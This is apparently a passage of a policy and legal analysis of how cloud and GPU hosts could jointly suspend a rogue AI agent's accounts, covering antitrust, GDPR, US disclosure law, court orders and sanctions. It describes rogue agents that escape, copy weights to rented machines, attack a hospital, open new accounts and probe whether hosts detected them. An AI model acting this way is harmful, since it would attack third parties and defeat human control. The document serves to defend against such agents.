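Customers would still bear the cost of honest mistakes, so the members could pay into a compensation fund. If each wrongly held customer lost $1,750 in six hours, the fund would pay $17,500 for the 10 mistakes in the earlier calculation and $875,000 for the 500 mistakes from clues that often matched the same people. The hosts would then have a financial reason to test their clues before relying on them.

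## When would joint suspension break competition law?

A host acting alone can usually refuse any customer, but if several competing hosts agree to refuse the same one, that customer may be able to sue them for a group boycott. The Sherman Act, the main US competition (antitrust) statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a customer who wins can collect three times its losses. The company in the earlier calculation, which lost $147,000 during a three-week suspension, could collect $441,000.

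Boycotts attract scrutiny because competition normally protects customers from unfair refusals. If one host turns a business away, another has a reason to take its money. Hosts that jointly suspend a rogue agent want to stop it from switching to another host, so their agreement looks like a boycott even if every account they close belongs to the agent.

### Red cards and office supplies

US courts treat some boycotts as automatically illegal, so once a customer proves that the agreement existed, the companies involved can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

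The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) is a classic case of a boycott that was illegal whatever its justification. The Guild's 176 members made women's clothes, including more than 60% of those that sold for at least $10.75 wholesale. Other companies copied their designs, which no patent or copyright protected, and sold the copies for less. The members agreed not to supply any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent members red cards naming uncooperative shops, audited the members' books and fined those that sold to the named shops. It also ran tribunals, with appeals, to decide which dresses were copies.

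The Guild wanted to prove that all this was reasonable and necessary to protect the industry. The Court held that the evidence was irrelevant, because the members had set out to destroy a competing kind of business. It added that their combination would have been illegal even if copying designs had been unlawful in every state.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient in a later case about Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops. In 1978 the cooperative expelled a member, Pacific, without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost its yearly rebate, which had been about $10,000. In 1985 the Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because a cooperative needs rules to function and Pacific had not shown that this one had market power or controlled something its competitors needed.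 The lower courts therefore had to apply the rule of reason.

The Court also described the boycotts it had condemned automatically. Those boycotts generally cut competitors off from something they needed, and the companies behind them often dominated the market. There was usually no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better.

Suspending an agent that is guessing a hospital's passwords doesn't fit this description well. The agent doesn't compete with the hosts, and they have an obvious reason to remove it. But the largest cloud providers have market power, and AI companies need their GPUs. If those providers jointly suspended a start-up whose model competes with theirs, a court could well treat the suspension as a traditional boycott.

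Hosts might reply that they were only stopping a crime. In a similar case about hats, *Millinery Creators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission*, a lower court thought that a boycott to prevent an illegal act "may be unobjectionable" if it didn't eliminate beneficial competition. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the dressmakers, hosts can't safely rely on this argument alone, and would do better to show that they had no competitor to harm.

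### Does the government's 2014 assurance still stand?

In 2014 the two agencies that enforce US antitrust law, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tried to reassure companies that feared legal trouble for warning one another about cyberattacks. Their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* explains that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies consider why the companies are sharing, what they share and whether the sharing is likely to harm competition. Technical data such as an IP address or a malware hash reveals little to a competitor about prices, output or business plans.

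The statement relies partly on advice DOJ gave the Electric Power Research Institute in 2000. The institute planned to exchange information about security weaknesses and perhaps live attacks. DOJ had no objection as long as participants shared only security information and didn't discuss prices, purchasing or future products.

None of this covers an agreement to suspend accounts, and a footnote suggests that such an agreement could raise concerns. According to the footnote, when manufacturers wanted to share fixes for the Year 2000 computer bug, DOJ warned that it would be concerned if they "agreed not to deal with certain suppliers".

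The agencies don't appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, but they have withdrawn the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, on which much of the statement's reasoning rests. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The FTC asked specifically about data sharing and conditions on dealing with competitors, so the new guidelines could help hosts a great deal.

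The agencies withdrew the old guidelines partly because they didn't reflect later court decisions, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. The withdrawal doesn't make sharing malware hashes legally riskier, since the rule of reason comes from the courts. The 2014 statement is still useful evidence of how the agencies think, but it never bound judges or stopped private customers from suing.

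### The exemption in the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection, but only while Congress keeps renewing it. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat.

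If Alder sends Birch the login key of an agent that is attacking a hospital, the exemption covers the exchange. It probably also covers Alder's staff helping Birch's staff to read the logs. Now suppose Alder and Birch agree that at three o'clock they will both suspend every account that uses the key. They could argue that this counts as helping to mitigate a threat. But another part of the Act lists conduct that the Act doesn't permit, including price-fixing, "boycotting" and exchanging customer lists.

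A court could read "boycotting" to mean only boycotts that would be illegal anyway, or any joint refusal to serve a customer. On either reading, hosts shouldn't rely on the exemption to cover the suspension itself. They would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law, where a brief hold on an attacker's account has a good chance of being found lawful.

The ban on exchanging customer lists affects how hosts should search for matches. If every host uploaded all its customers' payment tokens for software to compare, the upload might count as a customer list, even if the tokens were hashed. A host that sends only a suspected agent's details avoids most of this problem.

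### Who makes the decision?

The legal risk depends heavily on how much freedom each host keeps:

| Design | What the hosts agree | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each host decides alone | To exchange indicators and evidence | The lowest risk, and the 2015 Act exempts the exchange if the indicators qualify |
| Every host must suspend on a match | To refuse the same customers | The highest risk, especially if large hosts take part and the customer competes with one of them |
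| A neutral body decides | To obey its decisions, or only to consider them | Close to the second design if decisions are binding, and to the first if they are advice |

If each host decides alone, a customer would have to prove that the hosts secretly agreed to suspend accounts. Identical behaviour doesn't prove this by itself, but it can support other evidence. If Alder sends ten warnings and Birch closes all ten accounts within a minute, Birch will struggle to show that it made its own decision. Its position is much stronger if it rejected three of the warnings and recorded why.

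A common start time weakens this defence, because the hosts have then agreed on more than exchanging data. The agreement is still narrow if each host can stay out and every hold ends within a day. Stopping the agent's copies together seems worth the weaker defence.

Mandatory suspension is faster and gives a host less freedom to keep serving a rogue agent because it pays. It is also much more like the Guild's red cards, particularly if members are fined for disobeying. Objective criteria help most when suspension is mandatory, because they replace each host's judgement. For example, the rules could require suspension only after a confirmed break-in and a match on two independent clues. If each host decides for itself, agreeing on identical criteria could make their decisions look less independent.

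A neutral body can keep competitors from judging one another's customers or seeing one another's data, but only if it is neutral in practice. The Guild also had tribunals, and the Court objected to them as part of an "extra-governmental agency". A body whose staff and funding came mostly from the three largest clouds would face the same objection when it judged one of their rivals.

Open membership matters more as membership becomes more valuable. If governments and large AI companies bought computing power only from members, a GPU firm that couldn't join might lose most of its business. Membership would then resemble the essential resource that Pacific failed to show. A scheme that uses purchasing rules to attract hosts should therefore admit any host that meets published security standards and charge small hosts a fee they can afford.

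In all three designs, the shared data should exclude prices, spare capacity and the number of GPUs a customer rents, and its use should be limited to safety and security, as in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

An appeal process gives limited legal protection. In the Northwest case, the Court held that fair procedures can't make an automatically illegal boycott lawful, and that their absence doesn't make a lawful boycott illegal. Fair procedures can matter more if Congress has authorised an industry to police itself. The Court drew this distinction from *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), in which the exchange ordered members to disconnect their direct telephone lines to an outside broker without giving him notice or a reason. Securities law gave the exchange some protection from antitrust claims, but not when it acted so unfairly. If Congress protected joint suspension, courts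 might well expect hosts to hear appeals.

Appeals are still worth having because they shorten mistaken suspensions. A host that decides alone can hear its own customers' appeals. If suspension is mandatory, a host may be unable to restore the account, so the customer would need one central appeal whose outcome binds every host.

### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the purpose ("object") or effect of restricting competition. It also covers decisions by trade associations and looser forms of coordination, so hosts can't avoid it by leaving the decision to suspend an account to an industry body. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

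An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if the companies prove four things. Applied to joint suspension, they would have to show that:

1. it brings a real benefit, such as fewer attacks from rented machines;
2. customers get a fair share of that benefit;
3. each restriction is necessary to achieve it;
4. enough competition remains between hosts.

The third condition is probably the hardest for mandatory suspension to meet. Hosts would struggle to prove that they needed a duty to suspend if independent decisions with a common start time would stop agents nearly as well. They would need evidence, perhaps from rehearsals, that voluntary action left too many accounts running.

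EU courts have also accepted some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim and go no further than necessary. In 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Regulators often treat collective boycotts as such agreements, so hosts should write down the scheme's security purpose and limit its rules to that purpose.

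### The lawsuit over slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

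The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They argue that the leaders' statements formed an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this would make their subscriptions worth less. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the claims.

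The alleged slowdown would affect every customer of the companies' main product. Sharing abuse indicators affects particular accounts because of what they have done, and hosts continue to compete on price, speed and quality for everyone else. A company could also profit from a slowdown if it and its rivals all spent less on research, whereas a host that suspends a paying agent normally loses revenue.

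The subscribers' case is harder to prove in one respect, because they have to show that a public essay and some approving replies amounted to an agreement, whereas members of a suspension scheme would have signed one. The lawsuit's arguments would fit such a scheme much better if hosts used it to refuse GPUs to anyone training a model above a certain size, because they would then be restricting AI development generally.

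### Would a new exemption help?

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay and wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption or new law before starting work. The subscribers' lawyers object to private agreements made without an exemption, not to companies asking for one.

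Supporters of a waiver can point out that the threat of triple damages discourages even harmless cooperation. A cautious lawyer may tell a company to stay silent when a quick warning would have prevented an attack. However, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the large AI companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

The US government has also been sceptical. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another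 senior US official was more open, and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Others thought Congress would write a poor exemption, or one that technology soon made obsolete. At least one was willing to accept an exemption, because explicit coordination without clear limits could be a slippery slope.

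Another expert objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that as a defence. So hosts would be unwise to argue that stopping rogue agents is worth some loss of competition. A safer argument is that honest hosts and customers can compete better when fewer machines are being used for fraud and attacks.

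The panel was asked about slowing AI, and joint suspension is easier to defend. Lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hosts could start with a scheme in which each decides alone whether to suspend an account, and ask the DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The power institute got its assurance through such a letter in 2000.

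Such a letter wouldn't stop a customer from suing. If that risk deterred hosts from taking part, Congress could add a narrow exemption to the 2015 Act for agreements on when to place a temporary hold, as long as each host still decided for itself whether to place one. The exemption would protect the part of joint suspension that the Act now leaves uncertain, without letting AI companies agree to slow down.

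## Which customer data may providers exchange under data protection law?

Data protection law protects living people, so a rogue agent has no rights under it. But the agent's accounts may contain a real person's details if it used a stolen identity or card, or hijacked a customer's account. The law also protects a company's employees, including their names in work email addresses, though not the company itself. A host that has just found an agent rarely knows whether its sign-up details are stolen or invented, so it should treat them as a real person's.

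The strictest rules that most large hosts face are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Suppose Alder is now a German host and Birch an American one. Alder finds a rented machine guessing passwords on a hospital's website. The account is in the name of Anna, a dentist in Hamburg. The agent stole her email address and card details. Alder sends Birch a payment token and a hash of the email address. Anna is also a customer of Birch.

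### Does hashing make an email address anonymous?

The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so Alder might hope that hashing the address would exempt it.

Hashing an address usually doesn't prevent the recipient from identifying the customer. Birch can hash its own customers' addresses in the same way, and if one matches, it knows that the hash is Anna's. As with IP addresses, Birch could also hash every address on a leaked list, and a single modern GPU could test ten billion of them within ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not members who have the key.

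The main precedent is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had asked a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's identity with a random code that only the Board could link to a name. Hiding identities in a way that can be reversed is called pseudonymisation.

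The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were still personal data for the Board, but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor work out who wrote them by cross-checking with other information. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which courts should interpret the same way as the GDPR.

Unlike Deloitte, Birch has a customer list to check the hash against. The hash is therefore personal data for Birch if it matches a customer, and for Alder whether or not it matches. A payment token that works only at Alder might not identify anyone to Birch, but then it couldn't help Birch find an account either. In general, an indicator that lets a host find a person's account can't be anonymous to that host.

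### Does Alder have a legal reason to share?

Alder needs a legal basis for sending the data. Consent won't work, since asking the account holder would warn the agent. The best candidate is "legitimate interests", which has three parts:

1. **Interest.** Alder must have a lawful and specific aim, such as stopping the attack on the hospital. Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest. It mentions preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code.
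2. **Necessity.** Alder must send no more than it needs to. Recital 49 covers only what is "strictly necessary and proportionate".
3. **Balance.** The interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people affected. Anna could lose the account she uses for her work, so this depends partly on how carefully Birch checks a match.

Recital 49 names network operators, security companies and emergency response teams, but not cloud hosts as such. This probably matters little, because hosts can have legitimate interests that no recital lists. The legitimate-interest argument is weaker for sharing data about an agent that pays its bills and has attacked nobody. Alder would have to explain what harm that sharing prevents.

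The necessity test also suggests an order for sharing. Alder could first send the agent's login key, the hash of its start-up script and the address of its backup server. These contain little or no information about Anna, and they wouldn't match the account she opened herself. If they produced no matches, Alder could then send the email hash and payment token, marked as possibly stolen.

Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company can process data about criminal offences only under the control of an official authority or where a law with suitable safeguards allows it. UK law expressly includes alleged offences, while practice within the EU varies on when a suspicion counts. Alder should avoid writing that Anna has hacked a hospital, because that accuses her of a crime and is untrue. Writing "A machine on this account guessed passwords from 9:10 to 9:40" is safer, but a list of people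 suspected of computer crimes could well need its own legal authority.

### Notice, deletion and transfer abroad

When Alder collects customers' data, it must tell them who may receive it. The Single Resolution Board failed to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments. The CJEU held that the duty applied whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte, because the duty concerns the relationship between the person and whoever collects the data. So hashing the data doesn't remove the need for notice. Alder's privacy notice could say that the company shares account details with other cloud and AI companies to stop attacks, without revealing which accounts it has reported.

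A person can also ask Alder who received their data, and Alder generally has to name the recipients. An agent could make such a request in Anna's name to find out whether hosts had discovered it. Alder has a month to answer and may check who is asking, so it can normally finish a joint suspension first. The GDPR may also apply to Birch if Birch offers services to people in Europe. Where it applies, Birch must normally tell Anna within a month that it has her data. Birch can delay if telling her would seriously undermine the investigation, but that reason largely stops applying once the hosts have acted.

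The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary. Birch might want to keep Anna's hash for a year in case the agent returns, but Anna could then have trouble opening accounts long after she had replaced her card. The hosts could agree to delete unmatched data when the incident closes, and to delete confirmed matches after a few months unless somebody renews them with new evidence.

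Finally, Alder needs a lawful way to send the data to the United States. It can rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if Birch has certified under it. The framework survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025, although the challenger appealed. Without that certification, the hosts can sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether US law would undermine them. They should do this before an incident, since lawyers are unlikely to finish it in the few hours before a joint hold.

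### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. It would probably apply if Birch's software suspended Anna's account because of a match, without human review. Birch would then need her explicit consent, a law authorising the decision, or a good argument that her contract made it necessary. If Birch relied on consent or the contract, Anna would also have the right to have a human step in, to give her side and to contest the decision.

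Article 22 may apply to a clearing house even if it only sends Birch a risk score and leaves the decision to Birch. The CJEU (2023) ruled on a similar arrangement involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because banks relied on it so strongly that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

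Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score is a decision, and pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. Whether a clearing house makes decisions would similarly depend on how its members behave. It would probably be making them if members suspended 98 of every 100 high-scoring accounts, but probably not if their staff investigated each account and left a third open. The records of rejected warnings that help hosts under competition law would therefore help here too.

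Human review after an automatic hold may come too late to satisfy Article 22, which is another reason for staff to check matches before the start time. Hosts that want fully automatic holds for emergencies would be safer with a law that authorises such holds.

### Would the proposed changes to the GDPR help?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would no longer count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The EU's data protection regulators objected that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

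National governments agreed on their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. It keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to have its position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two institutions must then negotiate, so the existing GDPR still applies.

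Neither version would change much for Alder and Birch, because Birch can identify its own customers. The difference could matter for a clearing house that holds only keyed hashes and has neither the key nor a customer list. Under the Commission's wording, the clearing house could argue more easily that the hashes weren't personal data while it stored them. But an earlier Council draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that data becomes personal for both sender and recipient once it reaches someone who can identify the person. Passing the hashes to Birch would therefore make them personal data for both the clearing house and Birch.

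By March, the Council's text no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The reform is therefore unlikely to make automatic suspensions easier for hosts.

### What US law allows

Birch now wants to tell Alder what it found. The main US federal law on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what companies that carry or store the public's communications can disclose voluntarily. It treats the contents of communications much more strictly than records about the customer:

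| Type of data | To another company | To a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as names, login times and payment tokens | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as legal process, consent or an emergency that threatens life |
| Contents, such as messages and probably stored files and prompts | Only under an exception, such as consent or protecting the host's own rights or property | Only under an exception, often with stricter requirements for legal process |

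As far as this Act is concerned, Birch can therefore send Alder the agent's login times and network addresses, but not a copy of its prompts or backup. The consent exception is hard to apply when the agent signed up under Anna's stolen name, because she never agreed to anything. Birch could send contents to protect its own systems, but it would have a weaker case if the agent were attacking only the hospital.

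A hash of the agent's start-up script is harder to classify because Birch computes it from a customer's file, yet it reveals almost nothing to anyone without that file. While it is in force, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably removes the doubt about sharing the hash, because it permits companies to share qualifying indicators despite other laws once they have removed unrelated personal information.

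Because the Act is stricter about disclosure to government, Birch couldn't routinely upload customer records to a clearing house run by a federal agency, as it could to a private one. But a private clearing house that doesn't provide communications or storage may fall outside the Act, and could then give the records to the police voluntarily. Privacy advocates object to a similar gap that lets agencies buy personal data from brokers. Members could prevent such handovers with a contract that forbids the clearing house to give customer records to any government without legal process.

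### Comparing lists without exchanging them

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one version, each company disguises its entries with a secret number.

Suppose Alder's list is Ann, Ben and Cem, and Birch's is Ben and Dee. A public rule turns Ann, Ben, Cem and Dee into the numbers 2, 5, 7 and 11. Alder's secret is 3 and Birch's is 5. After each calculation they divide by 47 and keep only the remainder.

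1. Alder raises each of its numbers to the power of 3 and sends the results to Birch. Ben's number becomes 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 31.
2. Birch raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends those to Alder. Ben becomes 23.
3. Each company applies its own secret to the numbers it received and sends the results back in the same order.
4. They compare the numbers that now carry both secrets.

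| List | Name | Starting number | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Ann | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Alder | Ben | 5 | 31 | **41** |
| Alder | Cem | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Birch | Ben | 5 | 23 | **41** |
| Birch | Dee | 11 | 29 | 43 |

The order of the secrets makes no difference, since (5³)⁵ and (5⁵)³ both equal 5¹⁵, so Ben ends up as 41 on both lists. Alder learns that Birch has two entries and that one is Ben, but not that the other is Dee. With numbers this small, either company could work backwards. Real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

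As in any search for matches, Alder should enter only the details of suspected agents. The hosts can also have Birch keep Alder's numbers in step 3 instead of sending them back, so that only Birch learns the matches. Birch could then investigate Anna's account and clear it without Alder learning that she was a customer.

The method fits the GDPR's rule against using more data than necessary, but it doesn't make the exchange anonymous. Birch still processes its customers' data to run the comparison, and a match identifies somebody. The method also can't distinguish an agent from its victim. A dishonest member could enter a rival's likely customers and see which ones matched, so hosts would need to limit the number of entries and audit where they came from. Small differences in spelling also prevent a match.

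### Regulators and privacy groups

Regulators mostly accept sharing for a narrow purpose. In November 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office told banks, telecoms companies and online platforms that data protection law was no excuse for failing to share information that could stop scams. A 2025 UK law goes further and lets companies skip the balancing test when they need to use personal data to prevent or detect crime.

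The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, is more cautious. In 2023 it warned lawmakers that letting banks share suspicions could put people on blacklists and shut them out of financial services. The EU allowed the sharing anyway, under rules that apply from July 2027, but a bank must assess what it receives before acting against a customer. In July 2026 the Board also adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation, partly in response to the Single Resolution Board case, and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

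*When data relate to us*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, argues that pseudonymised data remains personal whoever holds it, because re-identification is possible, and that this status protects people from profiling and being singled out. The Court did not go this far, since its judgment allows that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. But EDRi's conclusion is right for most account indicators, because hosts share them to single out an account.

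Critics of strict rules worry more about uncertainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council's compromise for moving much of the reform into non-binding recitals and Board guidance. A small host that can't tell whether sharing a hash is lawful may not warn anyone.

Another objection, which clearer rules wouldn't answer, is that people who value their privacy can look like rogue agents. A journalist protecting a source may use a new email address, pay in cryptocurrency and hide their network address. Hosts could reply that they will share details only after a specific incident, and never because a customer seems secretive. That reply is convincing only if the scheme's rules forbid members to share signs of secrecy without such an incident, and someone outside the membership can check that they comply.

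## Who may order a coordinated suspension?

Any provider can suspend its own customers if its terms allow it, but nobody can currently order all the providers an agent uses to suspend it at the same time. The model's developer, an industry body, a court or a government could each do part of the job. Some of the powers politicians want over rogue AI apply mainly to the model's developer, so they wouldn't cover a copy running on GPUs rented from somebody else.

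| Decision maker or power | Can it close an account at a GPU host? | Can it make the developer stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A provider, under its own terms | Yes, but only its own accounts | No |
| The developer | No, it can only ask the host | Yes, on its own service |
| An industry body | Only at members that have agreed to obey | Only if the developer is a member |
| A US court | Yes, at hosts within its reach | Yes |
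| US sanctions | Yes, if the account belongs to a listed person or company | Rarely |
| The proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Mostly no | Yes, for the largest developers |
| The EU AI Act | No | Yes |
| A national order to a host in the EU | Yes, if national law allows it | Only for what the developer hosts |

### Decisions by companies

A host can suspend an account within minutes because it needs nobody's permission, but it can't make other hosts do the same. The model's developer often knows more about how the agent behaves. If the agent calls the model through the developer's service, the developer can cut it off without anyone's help. If the agent has copied secret weights to a rented machine, the developer could ask the host to remove them as stolen property, but it has no such claim if the weights are public.

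Developers also have a reason to stay quiet when their own agent has caused harm, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach suggests. Hosts therefore shouldn't need the developer's consent to act.

An industry body could require its members by contract to suspend accounts together, but it would risk organising an illegal boycott. The body would have no power over hosts that never joined. It may be most useful for keeping the list of contacts and setting the start time for a suspension, while each host decides whether to suspend its own customers.

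### A court order in one day

In June 2026, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of StealC, the password stealer, and Amadey, a program that criminals use to install StealC and other malware. The list of filings in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) shows how the case progressed:

1. **10 June.** Microsoft filed its complaint secretly in a federal court in Florida, against five unnamed defendants. It asked for an emergency order and permission to start collecting evidence early.
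2. **11 June.** The court granted both requests and kept the case sealed. The defendants couldn't object because they didn't know about it.
3. **23 to 25 June.** Microsoft asked the court to unseal the case and modify the temporary order. It announced the takedown on 24 June, and the court issued the modified order the next day.
4. **7 July.** The court granted a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends or the court changes it.

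Microsoft sought orders requiring the registries and registrars that manage domain names to hand over the domains or disable them, prevent any changes without the court's permission, and preserve the contents. The defendants had 21 days to respond after Microsoft notified them electronically, or they could lose by default.

Federal rules normally limit a temporary order to 14 days if the court issues it without hearing the other side, but the court can extend it. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a case about another botnet, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a temporary order on 30 May and extended it to 27 June, four weeks in total.

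The court's one-day response doesn't include the time Microsoft spent investigating. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes more than 200 malicious domains and network addresses, and the American order couldn't reach all of them. Shadowserver worked with police and a specialist registrar to seize other domains outside the United States, according to its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). Europol coordinated the police operation and Eurojust gave legal support, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports. StealC's operators still rebuilt at Virtualine.

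Microsoft's 2020 case against TrickBot is a closer precedent for compute accounts than orders disabling domains, which wouldn't stop a model running on a GPU. The TrickBot order let Microsoft and its partners disable the servers' network addresses, make their contents inaccessible and suspend all services to the operators, according to Microsoft's description quoted in *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (Schneier, 2020). Microsoft also relied on the All Writs Act in an earlier phishing case (*Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction*). Under this law, federal courts can sometimes order companies that did nothing wrong to help carry out a ruling.

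Paul Vixie, who helped create the first blocklist, doubted that the TrickBot approach would scale because too many addresses were "behind uncooperative national borders", according to Fortune (2020). The security company Intel 471 saw no significant early effect. A year later, TrickBot still worked well enough for criminals to rebuild Emotet with it.

An order should also cover accounts that investigators find later. When the operators of LummaC2, another password stealer, set up three replacement domains, the US government seized them the next day (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information Stealing Malware Operation*). An agent could open new accounts much faster than that, so hosts would need permission to add matching accounts to the order without a new hearing each time.

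The bigger obstacle to a court-ordered suspension of a rogue agent is that somebody has to sue. Microsoft could claim harm to itself and its customers, and a hospital under attack could make a similar claim. But if an agent pays its bills and has attacked nobody, there is no obvious plaintiff. The agent also isn't a legal person, so a plaintiff would have to sue the people behind it, and there may be no one in control.

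### Sanctions and software without an owner

The US government can act without a lawsuit by imposing sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block foreigners' property and transactions during a declared emergency, if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Once the Treasury lists a person or company, US hosts must stop serving them. The Treasury can also publish their cryptocurrency addresses, which hosts can check against their payment records.

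Sanctions would work against a foreign front company that rents GPUs for an agent, but much less well against the agent itself. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled on sanctions against Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from. It held that the Treasury couldn't block the programs that nobody could change or control, because they weren't anyone's property. A rogue agent's account and files could more easily count as property, because the account is a contract with a host and the files sit on that host's machine. But the government would still need to show that a foreigner had an interest in them, which would be difficult if the agent had escaped from an American company.

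President Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers relies on the same emergency law. The order would let the Commerce Department restrict particular foreigners' cloud accounts, but only after the department finishes its customer identification rule.

The government can use export controls to make a developer suspend access quickly, but an order aimed at some users can disconnect all of them if the developer can't tell them apart. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. The order wouldn't have stopped a copy of a model already running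 elsewhere.

### Would a kill switch law reach the host?

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order shutdowns. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)) would initially cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering the system to others had at least $500 million in revenue from it the previous year.

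After a serious incident, DHS could order such a company to stop the model, shut it down or suspend a particular account's access to it. This power could cover a cloud company that sells access to a large model, but generally not a GPU host whose customer runs a small public model, even if that model was attacking a hospital.

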